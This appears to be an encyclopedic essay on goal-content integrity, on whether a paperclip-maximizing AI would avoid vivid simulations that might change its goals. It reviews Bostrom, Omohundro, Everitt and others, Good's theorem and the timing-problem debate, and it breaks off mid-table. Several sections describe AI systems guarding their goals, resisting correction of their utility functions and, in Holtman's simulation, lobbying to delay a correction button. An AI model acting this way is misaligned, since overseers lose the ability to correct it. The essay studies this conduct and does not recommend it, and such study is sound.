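# Goal-content integrity and whether an AI would avoid simulation that could change its goals

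## Final goals, vivid simulation and the reason to keep a goal

In AI theory, an agent has goal-content integrity when its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, stay the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he argued that most capable agents would try to keep their goals intact, whatever those goals were. The usual examples of threats to an agent's goals are tampering by others and mistakes the agent makes while rewriting itself. If vividly picturing a situation can also change what an agent wants, an agent that means to keep its goals may have a reason not to picture it.

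An AI system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible plans to build a factory beside a town. It needs to predict how the residents will react, because lawsuits and blockades would slow production. It could use records of complaints and delays at several hundred earlier factories. Or it could simulate each resident in detail, including what it is like for a man with asthma to lie awake when the wind blows from the plant. This second method is vivid simulation, which means representing a situation richly enough to include what it is like for those in it, as well as facts about it. Vivid simulation might well give the better forecast, since this town may be unlike the others. But simulating the residents' distress this way might lead the system to care about them for their own sake, and it would then make fewer paperclips.

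### Goals, means and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes an instrumental goal as a stepping stone towards a final one. The factory and the forecast are both instrumental goals. If the system found a way to make more paperclips without a factory, it would drop the factory and lose nothing it cared about.

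The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he sees no reason why a mind with great skill at these could not use it to make paperclips, calculate the decimals of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. David Hume held a related view, that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that some desire must also be present. On Hume's view, the paperclip system could learn everything about the residents' suffering and remain unmoved. Bostrom argues that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them.

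The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of mind and goal are possible, not what happens to a particular mind when it runs a particular simulation. A very intelligent paperclip maximizer could exist, and vivid simulation could still change its goals.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, because some means help with almost any goal. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. In the factory case, improving its thinking and gaining more information are reasons for the AI to run the detailed simulation, but keeping its final goals may be a reason not to.

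### The argument for keeping a goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the case before Bostrom did, in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, so it defines what an agent of this type wants.

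In a talk that March, later published as a transcript (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), Omohundro observed that a system able to rewrite its own software benefits from a better algorithm for the rest of its future. A rewrite that subtly shifts its goals lasts just as long, and is a disaster by its current goals. He therefore expected the system to study itself closely and work out what it wants before changing anything. He summed up the point as "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". As an example, he imagined an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or "some suggestion from a malicious arsonist agent". The suggestion is the more interesting case because it gives the agent something to think about and doesn't require anyone to edit its code.

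An AI has reason to resist a change that adds a new goal, even if it keeps the old one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess-playing robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Likewise, the paperclip system has reason to avoid a simulation that would leave it also wanting the residents' welfare, even if it still wanted paperclips.

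Bostrom's version is short and does without the apparatus of utility functions. With its assumptions written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent has a final goal that reaches into the future.
2. How far the world comes to meet that goal depends partly on what the agent does later.
3. What the agent does later depends on the goals it has then.
4. So the present goal is more likely to come about if the agent still has it later.
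5. The agent chooses its actions now by its present goal, and therefore has a reason now to prevent changes to it.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, which settles which goal the agent uses to judge a change. Häggström asks his readers to imagine a paperclip maximizer considering whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. Because it has not yet changed its goal, it judges "better" by the number of paperclips, and in most situations keeping its goal leads to more of them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that the power to self-modify is harmless only in an agent that foresees what the modification will do and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that scored each future by whatever goal it would have in that future might swap a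 hard goal for an easy one. An agent that did not foresee the change would have no reason to guard against it, which matters for simulation because the change is a side effect of trying to learn something.

Bostrom thinks that goal-content integrity is in one sense more basic than survival. People tend to think the reverse, which he attributes to survival usually being one of our final goals. A software agent can copy itself or move to other hardware, so losing one copy matters little as long as something keeps pursuing the goal. A goal change that spreads to every copy is much worse for the agent than losing one copy.

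People disagree about how much this predicts about real agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom conflates. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. His target is the prediction that AI systems will seek power, but the same distinction applies to keeping a goal. It is hard to deny that keeping a goal would help achieve it, but whether an agent will protect the goal when that means giving up something else depends on what else it wants. The step from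 the first claim to the second looks automatic only for a pure paperclip maximizer, which wants nothing else.

Formal work on random or unspecified goals gives the argument some support, though it supports the claim about keeping goals more than the one about seeking power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to find that instrumental rationality would bias even an agent with random basic desires towards preserving them, as Bostrom conjectured. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concluded that the claim about power has at least some truth but may predict little, because without knowing what an agent wants, one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. This seems less of a problem for predicting goal-keeping, since an observer can often tell which option threatens a goal without knowing much about its content. Still,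 other considerations can outweigh a bias towards keeping goals. Something similar may be true of present systems. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, found that one language model, made to choose between losing an assigned goal and doing harm, traded off the importance of the goal against the severity of the harm.

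### When an agent would change its own goals

Bostrom allows four kinds of situation in which an agent might alter its final goals on purpose.

Social signaling applies when others can see an agent's goals and use them to decide how to deal with it. An agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain will miss out on good ones, so it may adopt keeping its past commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a variant in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and makes this known as a deterrent.

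Social preferences can lead an agent to change its goals when others care directly about what those goals are and the agent wants to please or frustrate them. Häggström describes a paperclip maximizer captured by a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximizer's source code. The captor offers to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximizer adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it encounters if the maximizer refuses. Accepting would result in more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites itself. Omohundro gives milder examples, such as an impoverished system that accepts payment to start valuing a marketer's products.

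An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. Finally, an agent may delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage or processing and covers situations that will almost certainly never arise.

In all four cases the agent still decides by its present goals. The captured maximizer, for example, gives up its paperclip goal because it expects that to lead to more paperclips. The reasoning behind goal-content integrity therefore still applies, but here it favors changing the goal. The same can happen with simulation. An agent that wanted to become compassionate might seek out the vivid simulation of suffering because the simulation would change its goals. A paperclip system whose factory depended on the town's trust might do the same, if the residents could check that it had really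 come to care about them.

The argument fits humans less well. Bostrom remarks that people often seem content to let their values drift, and suggests that this is often because they do not know precisely what their values are. Such people will want to remain able to revise their beliefs about their goals. But he grants that people sometimes knowingly let the goals themselves change. For example, someone deciding to have a child may predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake, even though she does not yet particularly value her future child and may not even like children. Bostrom suggests that she may want to be the kind of person who cares about someone else in that way, or that she may want the experience and social role of a parent, which unavoidably bring the shift in goals. Her goals may also conflict, and she may want to change some of them to reduce the conflict.

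Each of these explanations is plausible, and each treats her change of goal as serving a goal she already had. This protects the argument but leaves it with less content. If an observer can always find a prior goal that a welcome change served, no case of a person accepting a change could count against the claim that agents try to keep their goals. This problem does not arise for the paperclip maximizer, because its one goal is known in advance. People have no such specification of their goals, and many AI systems may not either.

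### What a simulation might change

Suppose the paperclip system runs the detailed simulation and afterwards behaves differently. At least four things could have changed.

It may have new beliefs, such as expecting the residents to block the access road within a month, when the statistics had suggested a year. It may also have new beliefs about its own goals. Omohundro notes that designers may leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, and such a system might learn from its reaction to the simulation what it had wanted all along. That would be goal discovery, with no change in what it wants for its own sake.

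The AI may have chosen new means. For example, it might fit expensive filters to the chimneys to keep residents from blocking roads in protest at the smoke. This would look like kindness, but an observer could tell the difference by checking whether the AI keeps the filters on once the residents can no longer interfere. Bostrom says explicitly that his argument covers only final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more.

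The agent's motivation may have shifted temporarily. A person who watches a film about a slaughterhouse may be unable to eat meat that evening but order a steak the next week. Similarly, an AI might favour the residents in its choices while the simulation is active, then return to its old pattern when it ends. A temporary motivation can still do lasting harm to a goal if the agent acts on it irreversibly, for instance by rewriting itself before the effect wears off. The agent would then have reason to delay its decisions until the effect has passed, which is a much smaller precaution than refusing to simulate.

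Alternatively, the final goal may have changed. In that case, the system now values the residents' welfare as an end in itself and will give up paperclips to benefit them after the simulation ends, when it has nothing to gain and no mistaken belief about the consequences.

The argument for goal-content integrity applies only to this last change. The system ran the simulation to get new beliefs and better means, and an agent that avoided them would be working against its own goal. In practice the four changes are easy to confuse, because any of them could lead the system to put filters on the chimneys.

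One view is that a capable agent that foresaw a change of the last kind would refuse to run the simulation, or would run it only in isolation. On this view, the agent would treat the vivid simulation as a danger to its goals and would give up some of the value of information if it had to. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, since an agent that abandons a goal does not, by doing so, fail to take a required means to any goal it has. On full-information accounts, a person's good is what she would want if fully and vividly informed. These accounts give reason to count vivid imagining as part of deliberating well, so that an agent that avoided it would be choosing in partial ignorance. Häggström defends the view that a superintelligent agent could reflect on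 its final goals as thoroughly as it liked and would rarely or never change them outside special strategic situations. This suggests that a simulation would inform the agent without changing its goals.

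## The view that a capable agent would avoid or contain such simulation

The main obstacle to this view is a well-known result in decision theory that an agent that maximizes expected value never does worse, on average, by getting free information before it chooses. The paperclip system could learn a lot about the town by simulating its residents vividly, so if the simulation took no resources, the system would seem to have no reason to refuse. But the result does not apply if the simulation could change the system's goals, because the proof assumes the agent wants the same things after learning as it did before.

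### Why free information normally helps

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes earlier versions by Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published hers in 1931.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the idea with a race between two horses, A and B, that are equally likely to win. A gambler can bet on either horse, which pays $1 if it wins and costs $2 if it loses, or not bet. Either bet loses 50 cents on average, so she does best not to bet. But she can first listen to an accurate weather forecast, and she knows that A has a three in four chance of winning in the rain and B has the same chance in sunshine. If she listens and then bets on the horse the weather favors, she gains 25 cents on average.

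The general proof compares two ways of choosing. Someone who acts without looking has to pick one act to cover everything she might have seen. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result, and she is free to pick the same act every time, so she cannot expect to do worse. If P(e) is the chance of observing e, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a after observing e, then:

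Σ<sub>e</sub> P(e) × max<sub>a</sub> EU(a | e) ≥ max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>e</sub> P(e) × EU(a | e)

The left side is the value of looking first and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal only if some single act is best whatever the agent observes. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants to maximize national income will do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one regime on all of them.

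Ahmed and Salow use "free" in a strict sense. Looking is free only if it takes no money or time, doesn't make the agent miss other opportunities, and doesn't affect the events that determine whether the agent's acts succeed. It can still change the agent's beliefs about those events.

Bostrom relies on the same result when he argues that most agents will want information as a means to their goals. In a footnote he defines the value of information as the difference between what an agent can expect from its best decisions with and without the information, and notes that this is never negative. He warns that such models are idealized and assume, for example, that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into its mind. He does not mention that they also assume the agent's goal stays fixed, which is the assumption that matters most for vivid simulation.

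### When learning changes the goal

As Torsell presents it, Good's proof uses the same utilities on both sides of the inequality. Neth states the assumption that utilities stay fixed and sets aside cases in which learning changes a person's utility function.

A small change to the horse race shows what happens without it. Suppose the forecaster praises horse B so warmly that the gambler comes to want to back B for its own sake, whatever the weather. She still hears the forecast correctly and knows exactly what it implies about each horse's chances. But she now bets on B in both sunshine, when she gains 25 cents on average, and rain, when she loses $1.25. Since rain and sunshine are equally likely, listening costs her an average of 50 cents, while not betting would cost her nothing. If she currently wants only money and can foresee this change, she should turn off the radio.

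She still picks the best act for each forecast, but she now judges the acts by her new goal. The left side of the inequality is therefore a sum of the values that the acts she picks have by her old goal, rather than the highest values she could get by that goal. The acts she picks may be the worst available by her old goal.

Economists have studied a milder form of this problem in people whose preferences shift over time. Carrillo and Mariotti's *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000) models someone who repeatedly decides whether to consume something that affects her future welfare, and who can freely learn how large that effect is. If she cannot commit her later selves to a plan, she may stop learning early. A smoker might prefer not to know exactly how dangerous cigarettes are, in case a reassuring answer led her to smoke more next year than she now thinks wise. In the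 model, every outcome in which she stops early for this reason is better for her successive selves than learning everything.

In a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not currently want people killed. The paperclip system has the same sort of reason to refuse the simulation, although thinking, rather than a pill, would change its goals.

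One recent theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it extends Good's result to learning about one's own values. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) proved that under fairly general conditions an agent can expect to gain by working out its values in more detail before it acts. In their main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. They can divide it or fight over it, and neither option looks better to either of them. On reflection they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that suits them both. London and Mohseni compare acting without this reflection to buying a bundle without knowing what is in it.

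Their theorem requires that the agent's present valuation of an option equal the average of the valuations it expects to have after reflecting. It therefore does not cover an agent that can predict which way its valuations will move, as the paperclip system can. That system values chimney filters only for the paperclips they save, and it expects to value them more after the simulation, because they would also help the residents breathe.

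Even an agent that met the condition might have no reason to go ahead with the simulation. Suppose the system doesn't care what color its paperclips are, and a certain simulation would make it prefer either red or blue ones, with equal chances. A paperclip of the preferred color would then count for 1.5 and one of the other color for 0.5. Each color still counts for 1 on average, so the condition holds. After the simulation, the system could make only the color it preferred and score 1.5 each time. But by its present goal it would have gained nothing, and it would lose if that color cost more to make. The agent gains by its present goal, as London and Mohseni claim, only if it accepts its later valuations as better statements of what it already wanted. They have such agents in mind, since they describe refinement as specifying more precisely the commitments an agent already endorses, and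 distinguish it from experiences that transform the agent. Their result is therefore a reason to seek goal discovery, but it doesn't refute the case against goal alteration.

### Simulating openly, in isolation or not at all

How much risk should the agent accept? Suppose the paperclip system expects to make 100 million paperclips if it plans its factory from statistics. If it simulates the residents openly, with nothing separating the simulation from the rest of its thinking, and its goal survives, the better forecast raises this to 110 million. But with probability *p* the simulation changes its goal. It then spends most of its effort on the residents and makes only 20 million. The expected number of paperclips, in millions, is:

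110 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 110 − 90*p*

This is more than 100 only if *p* is below 1/9, or about 11%. In general, the agent should accept the risk only if *p* is below the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss, which here is 10/90.

The system could also contain the simulation by running it in isolation and letting out only a summary, such as the date on which the residents would block the access road. The summary would omit some useful detail, so suppose the system now expects 104 million paperclips if its goals stay the same. With probability *q*, the simulation still changes its goals and it makes only 20 million. The expected number is then 104 − 84*q* million, which is more than 100 million only if *q* is below 1/21, or just under 5%.

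Open simulation is better than contained simulation when 110 − 90*p* is greater than 104 − 84*q*, that is, when *p* < (1 + 14*q*)/15. If the isolation never leaks, this threshold is 1/15, or about 7%. Below that risk the system should simulate openly even if it has a perfect sandbox, because using the sandbox reduces its output by six million paperclips. When *p* is between 1/15 and 1/9, the choice depends on how much the isolation leaks. When *p* is above 1/9, the system should use isolation if *q* is below 1/21 and otherwise rely on statistics.

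| Chance that an open run changes the goal | Chance that a contained run changes it | Expected paperclips, open (millions) | Expected paperclips, contained (millions) | Expected paperclips, no simulation (millions) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 105.5 | 103.2 | 100 | Open |
| 10% | 1% | 101.0 | 103.2 | 100 | Contained |
| 10% | 4% | 101.0 | 100.6 | 100 | Open |
| 20% | 1% | 92.0 | 103.2 | 100 | Contained |
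| 20% | 10% | 92.0 | 95.6 | 100 | No simulation |

The numbers are made up, but they show that, on this view, an agent that cares only about its present goal would still simulate openly if the risk were small enough.

For a very capable agent with a long future, however, the acceptable risk may be tiny. A better forecast may help with one factory, but a changed goal affects everything the agent does afterwards. Suppose the system plans to build 10,000 such factories. The simulation would add 10 million paperclips once, while a changed goal would mean 80 million fewer at every factory. The system should simulate openly only if *p* is below about 1 in 80,000. (If one simulation improved the forecasts for all 10,000 factories, the threshold would return to 1/9.) Small risks also add up. If every simulation had an independent 1% chance of changing the goal, the system would more likely than not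 have a different goal after 69 simulations.

Bostrom makes a similar suggestion about a single agent that controls the world and has no serious rivals. If the agent is not certain it will remain stable, it might choose not to develop technologies that could threaten its internal stability, even useful ones. His example is a world government that declines to develop technology that would make rebellion easier. A simulation method that might turn the agent against its own goal seems to be a technology of this kind.

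Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that made a trade of this kind. The agent ran a car factory for 25 time steps, earning 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The public would press a button after the sixth step unless lobbying delayed it, and the agent would then lose 2 points for each new petrol car. At each step, the agent could make ten cars, or make nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for a later press. Lobbying meant giving up 2 points, while an extra step of petrol production gained 10. The agent lobbied whenever this could delay the press, and it prevented the press for the whole run when each round of lobbying added a delay of 1.5 steps or more. The experiment only partly matches goal-guarding, because the agent's reward function also covers what happens after the press. When Holtman raised the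 post-press reward for electric cars to 2.5 points or more, the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

The case for isolation also fits a principle that Ahmed and Salow propose in place of Good's theorem. They advise an agent to make its act depend on the answer to a question, and hold that looking at the evidence before acting is rational only as a way of doing this. The paperclip system wants its building plans to depend on how the residents will react. A contained simulation can achieve this if its output is correct, and the system has no further use for knowing what it is like to be the man with asthma.

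### Which agents would guard their goals

Not every agent would do this calculation. Everitt and colleagues modeled agents that, at each step, choose an ordinary action and their utility function for the next step. They compared three value functions, which estimate how much utility a course of action will bring.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score. An agent with a *hedonistic* value function scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it makes the replacement. They proved that no other policy gets a higher score by this measure. Afterwards the agent has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep getting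 perfect scores.

An agent with an *ignorant* value function scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts the future as if it would keep its present policy whatever it did to itself. It therefore sees no difference between changing itself and leaving itself alone, so it may change itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits.

An agent with a *realistic* value function also scores the future by its present utility function, but it correctly predicts what its changed self would do. The realistic chess player sees that it would stop trying to win after the replacement, so it leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, any changes it makes to itself will leave its later choices just as good by its original utility function.

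The same distinction applies to the factory. Suppose an open simulation has a 20% chance of changing the paperclip system's goal, and that the changed system would score its future at 150 by its new goal, because contented residents are easier to produce than paperclips.

| Value function | Goal used to score the future | Goal it expects to act on later | Value of simulating openly | Value of not simulating | Choice |
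|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever it has at the time | Whichever it has at the time | 118 | 100 | Simulate |
| Ignorant | Present goal | Present goal | 110 | 100 | Simulate |
| Realistic | Present goal | Whichever it has at the time | 92 | 100 | Do not simulate |

Only the realistic system has any reason to protect its goal. The hedonistic system becomes more inclined to run the simulation as the chance that it will change the system's goal rises, and the ignorant system runs it however high that chance is.

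Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not settle what a realistic agent would do about simulation, because in their model the agent can always take the same action in the world without changing its utility function, so it loses nothing by keeping its goal. A realistic agent may be unable to get the useful information from a vivid simulation without risking a change of goal, so it has to weigh one against the other. If the risk were 5%, it would run the simulation without containment and accept the risk. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

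They also point out that a realistic agent will resist attempts to fix a mistake in its original utility function. If the designers intended the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. An agent that refuses to vividly simulate the people it affects could be showing a mild version of the same behavior.

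### Steering away from adversarial inputs

The AI researcher Alex Turner has made a related argument that doesn't require the agent to have a utility function or to rewrite itself. He thinks of values as influences on decisions, each active only in some situations. Choosing what to think about next is also a decision, so if an agent can reflect on its own thinking, its values will influence its thoughts as well as its actions.

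Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If the boy cares about working hard, he will look for ways to get his work done. He gains nothing by fooling anyone, and he would get less done if he fooled himself. If he cares instead about doing what his mother would rate as hard work, he has a reason to look for anything that earns a high rating, including ways of fooling her, and he will find more of them the cleverer he is.

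The same goes for an AI that values diamonds. It could improve its methods of making them, or it could search through a huge range of possible plans, including some that involve simulating hostile superintelligences. One of those superintelligences might convince the AI that a worthless plan would produce an enormous number of diamonds. The plan would be an adversarial input, because it would get its high rating by exploiting a flaw in the AI's judgment. The AI can predict, without thinking the plan through, that searching in this way would lead to fewer diamonds, so it works on its production methods instead.

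Turner accepts that such an AI could still be fooled by accident. Any agent that picks the best-looking of many options will tend to pick some it has overrated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. But he claims that a reflective agent would not go looking for its own worst errors, so its mistakes will usually be small.

One objection is that a smarter AI considers more plans, which should mean it could make the worst errors again. Turner answers that an AI that values diamonds would not want to become smarter in a way that led it to deceive itself, and would not do so if it could predict the result. That seems right, but it depends heavily on the AI's ability to recognize dangerous ways of thinking before it tries them.

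### Misleading and accurate simulations

Turner's hostile superintelligence wins by deception, but the man with asthma does not have to deceive anyone. Even if the paperclip system simulates him accurately and learns only true things about him, it may end up caring about him and making fewer paperclips. A misleading simulation could hijack the system by exaggerating his symptoms, or by happening to produce a phrase that triggers a quirk in how the system evaluates outcomes.

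Part of the case against misleading simulations does not depend on goals changing. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, by adopting the probabilities it had already assigned conditional on the evidence it receives. Neth shows that an agent with some doubt about this can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. In one of his examples, a charming stranger at the racetrack offers a gambler an opinion about the horses. If she suspects that the stranger might talk her into a bad bet, she may do better not to listen. Neth also quotes Ramsey's remark that learning something can, for psychological reasons, alter a person's whole system of beliefs. An agent might have similar doubts about how it would react to a very vivid simulation, even if it trusted itself with statistics.

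Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which someone knows in advance that looking will mislead her. A clock has a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and a quick look narrows the position to three neighboring ones. For 60 cents she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, a look leaves her with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She loses in the same way wherever the hand is, so she does better not to look. The example depends on the disputed assumption that she cannot tell exactly what evidence she has received, because otherwise she could work out that the hand is on the middle number. If the assumption holds, she has a good reason not to look even though her goal never changes.

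Turner's argument can extend to accurate simulations. Suppose the diamond-making AI considers vividly simulating the lives of people who mine diamonds, and predicts that it would come to care about them and end up with fewer diamonds. It can then reason as it did about the hostile superintelligence, because that reasoning requires only the prediction that a line of thought leads to fewer diamonds, whether or not the simulation is accurate.

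But a simulation's accuracy does affect what the AI gives up by avoiding it. The AI loses little by avoiding a hostile superintelligence's sales pitch, which would contain no reliable information about diamonds, but by avoiding an accurate simulation of the miners it loses a better forecast of how they will behave. Turner's argument is enough to explain why an agent would avoid a hijacking, but explaining why it would avoid an accurate simulation also requires showing that the risk to the goal outweighs the value of the information, as in the factory example.

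On the other hand, an accurate simulation may be harder to recover from than a trick. An AI tricked into a false belief about how many diamonds a plan will produce can count the diamonds later, discover the mistake and go back to its old methods. But if an accurate simulation has led it to care about the miners, it has no false belief to discover, and judged by its new goal, the change was an improvement. An agent that wants to protect its present goal therefore can't rely on its later self to reverse the change, which is probably the best reason to think a careful agent would be wary of accurate simulations too.

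The extension is less convincing for an agent with several values. Turner gives the example of a man who is kind to his wife except at a certain vacation home, where he has serious problems with anger. Knowing this, he stays away from the house. Most people would say that he is protecting what he really cares about. A rich man might likewise stay away from hospitals because he knows that visiting one makes him want to give his money to the patients. He is also avoiding a place that would strengthen one of his motives at the expense of the others. But he may already care about the patients, in which case a visit would make him act on an existing value rather than give him a new one. Turner's argument explains how the values that are active when an agent decides what to think about could keep other values from gaining influence, but it does not establish that only the active values are the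 agent's final goals.

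## The view that instrumental rationality does not require keeping a goal

The case for avoiding a vivid simulation assumes that an agent makes a mistake, by the standard of its own goal, when it knowingly lets that goal change and gets too little in return. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject this assumption in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025). On their view, the paperclip system could run the simulation, certain that it would end up caring about the residents instead of paperclips, without being irrational at any point.

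### Choosing means and choosing ends

Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. A woman who wants to catch the 8:15 train and knowingly stays in bed until 8:30 fails at means-rationality. If she asks whether the job she commutes to is worth having and decides it isn't, she is exercising ends-rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality the way they define means-rationality.

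Bostrom and Omohundro can appeal only to means-rationality. They want their arguments to cover almost any capable agent, and according to the orthogonality thesis an agent can be extremely intelligent without having good reasons for its ends. Ends-rationality also would not reliably support keeping a goal, since an agent that found no reason for its goal might drop it.

The distinction weakens some of the examples that make goal-keeping look obviously rational. Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him want to kill, but he also believes that killing is wrong, which gives him a reason not to become a killer. Southan, Ward and Semler allow for such reasons, but point out that defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis cannot rely on them, because the thesis does not assume that anything is really right or wrong. A change of goal can also damage a person's well-being, which an AI might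 not have. A man who stops wanting to see his friends may become lonely, and he has then made a mistake even if he always took the means to the goals he had at the time.

### The timing problem

Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night, when no one is offering her cake, she decides to give up this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines, so at no point does she refuse cake while she has the goal. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. They call this the timing problem, because there seems to be no time at which the agent goes wrong.

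Ronya's case is persuasive partly because she wants cake, and most people want to eat cake tomorrow only if they will still feel like it then. Many other wants have no such condition. A mother who wants her daughter to be safe in ten years wants this whether or not she will still care by then. If she learned that an illness would make her indifferent, she would probably make arrangements now. Southan himself has granted that cake is not the best example.

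A critic of the paper offers a harder case, simplified from another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half done.

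Southan, Ward and Semler consider the objection that Marian should have looked ahead, which they call the delay objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational for her to make sure today that she will lack something she needs tomorrow, for example by giving away her only paintbrush. But they claim that "this is not true when the means in question is the goal itself". If she gave away the brush, she would wake up on the second day still wanting a blue wall but unable to paint it, whereas if she no longer has the goal, she wakes up wanting something else, and leaving half the wall unpainted does not frustrate anything she then wants.

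### When Marian goes wrong

The critic replies that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Someone is irrational if they fail to take a necessary means to their goal, and Marian does this while she still has the goal. It doesn't matter whether anyone is disappointed on the second day, because a person can fail to achieve a goal without being irrational, as a painter does if the wall collapses in an earthquake.

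This reply seems right, and the philosopher John Broome's Instrumental Requirement helps to show why. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* quotes the requirement, in which every condition applies to a single time. It covers someone who intends an end, believes that the end will not come about unless a certain means is in place, and believes that the means will not be in place unless she intends it now. Rationality then requires her to intend the means now. Marian meets all these conditions on the first day. Her end is a blue wall, the means is still having her goal tomorrow, and only a deliberate press of the button will secure that means. Broome's requirement contains no exception for a means that consists in having a goal.

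However, the requirement rules out only a combination of attitudes, so Marian can satisfy it either by pressing the button or by no longer intending that the wall be blue. Ronya may satisfy it in the second way. If deciding to give up her goal is enough to end it, she never intends to eat Tuesday's cake while declining the means. Marian cannot be defended this way, because she goes on wanting a blue wall for the rest of the day after deciding to let the goal lapse. The timing problem therefore seems to hold for an agent that drops a goal immediately, but not for one that keeps a goal while allowing something to remove it later.

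An agent that is never irrational at any particular moment might still be irrational overall. *Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably Over Time* discusses a case from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, in which someone means to write a book but keeps doing other things until it is too late. No single delay made the book impossible, so Tenenbaum suggests that she was irrational without going wrong at any particular moment. Southan, Ward and Semler therefore need to show more than that Marian is never irrational at any particular moment. The case doesn't refute them, though, because the would-be writer wanted to write the book all along, while Marian stops wanting the wall.

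Tenenbaum's theory would also apply to Marian's first day. Brunero explains in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* that Tenenbaum thinks instrumental requirements come from what a person is intentionally doing, not from what she intends. Brunero finds this too narrow, but that doesn't matter here, because Marian both intends to paint the wall and is painting it.

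### Scoring a future in which the goal has changed

Much of the dispute comes down to which goal an agent uses to score the future. Let *s*<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at time *t*, and let *V*<sub>t</sub> be the standard by which the agent judges states at that time. *V*<sub>0</sub> is its standard when it makes the choice. It could add up future value in either of these ways:

Fixed standard: Σ<sub>t</sub> *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>)

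Shifting standard: Σ<sub>t</sub> *V*<sub>t</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>)

In Everitt and colleagues' models, realistic agents use the fixed standard and hedonistic agents use the shifting one. Suppose a finished wall scores 10 by Marian's present standard and an unfinished one scores 0. If she doesn't press the button, she will want to spend the second day reading a novel, which will score 12 by the standard she has then.

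| How Marian compares her options | Press the button | Don't press | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
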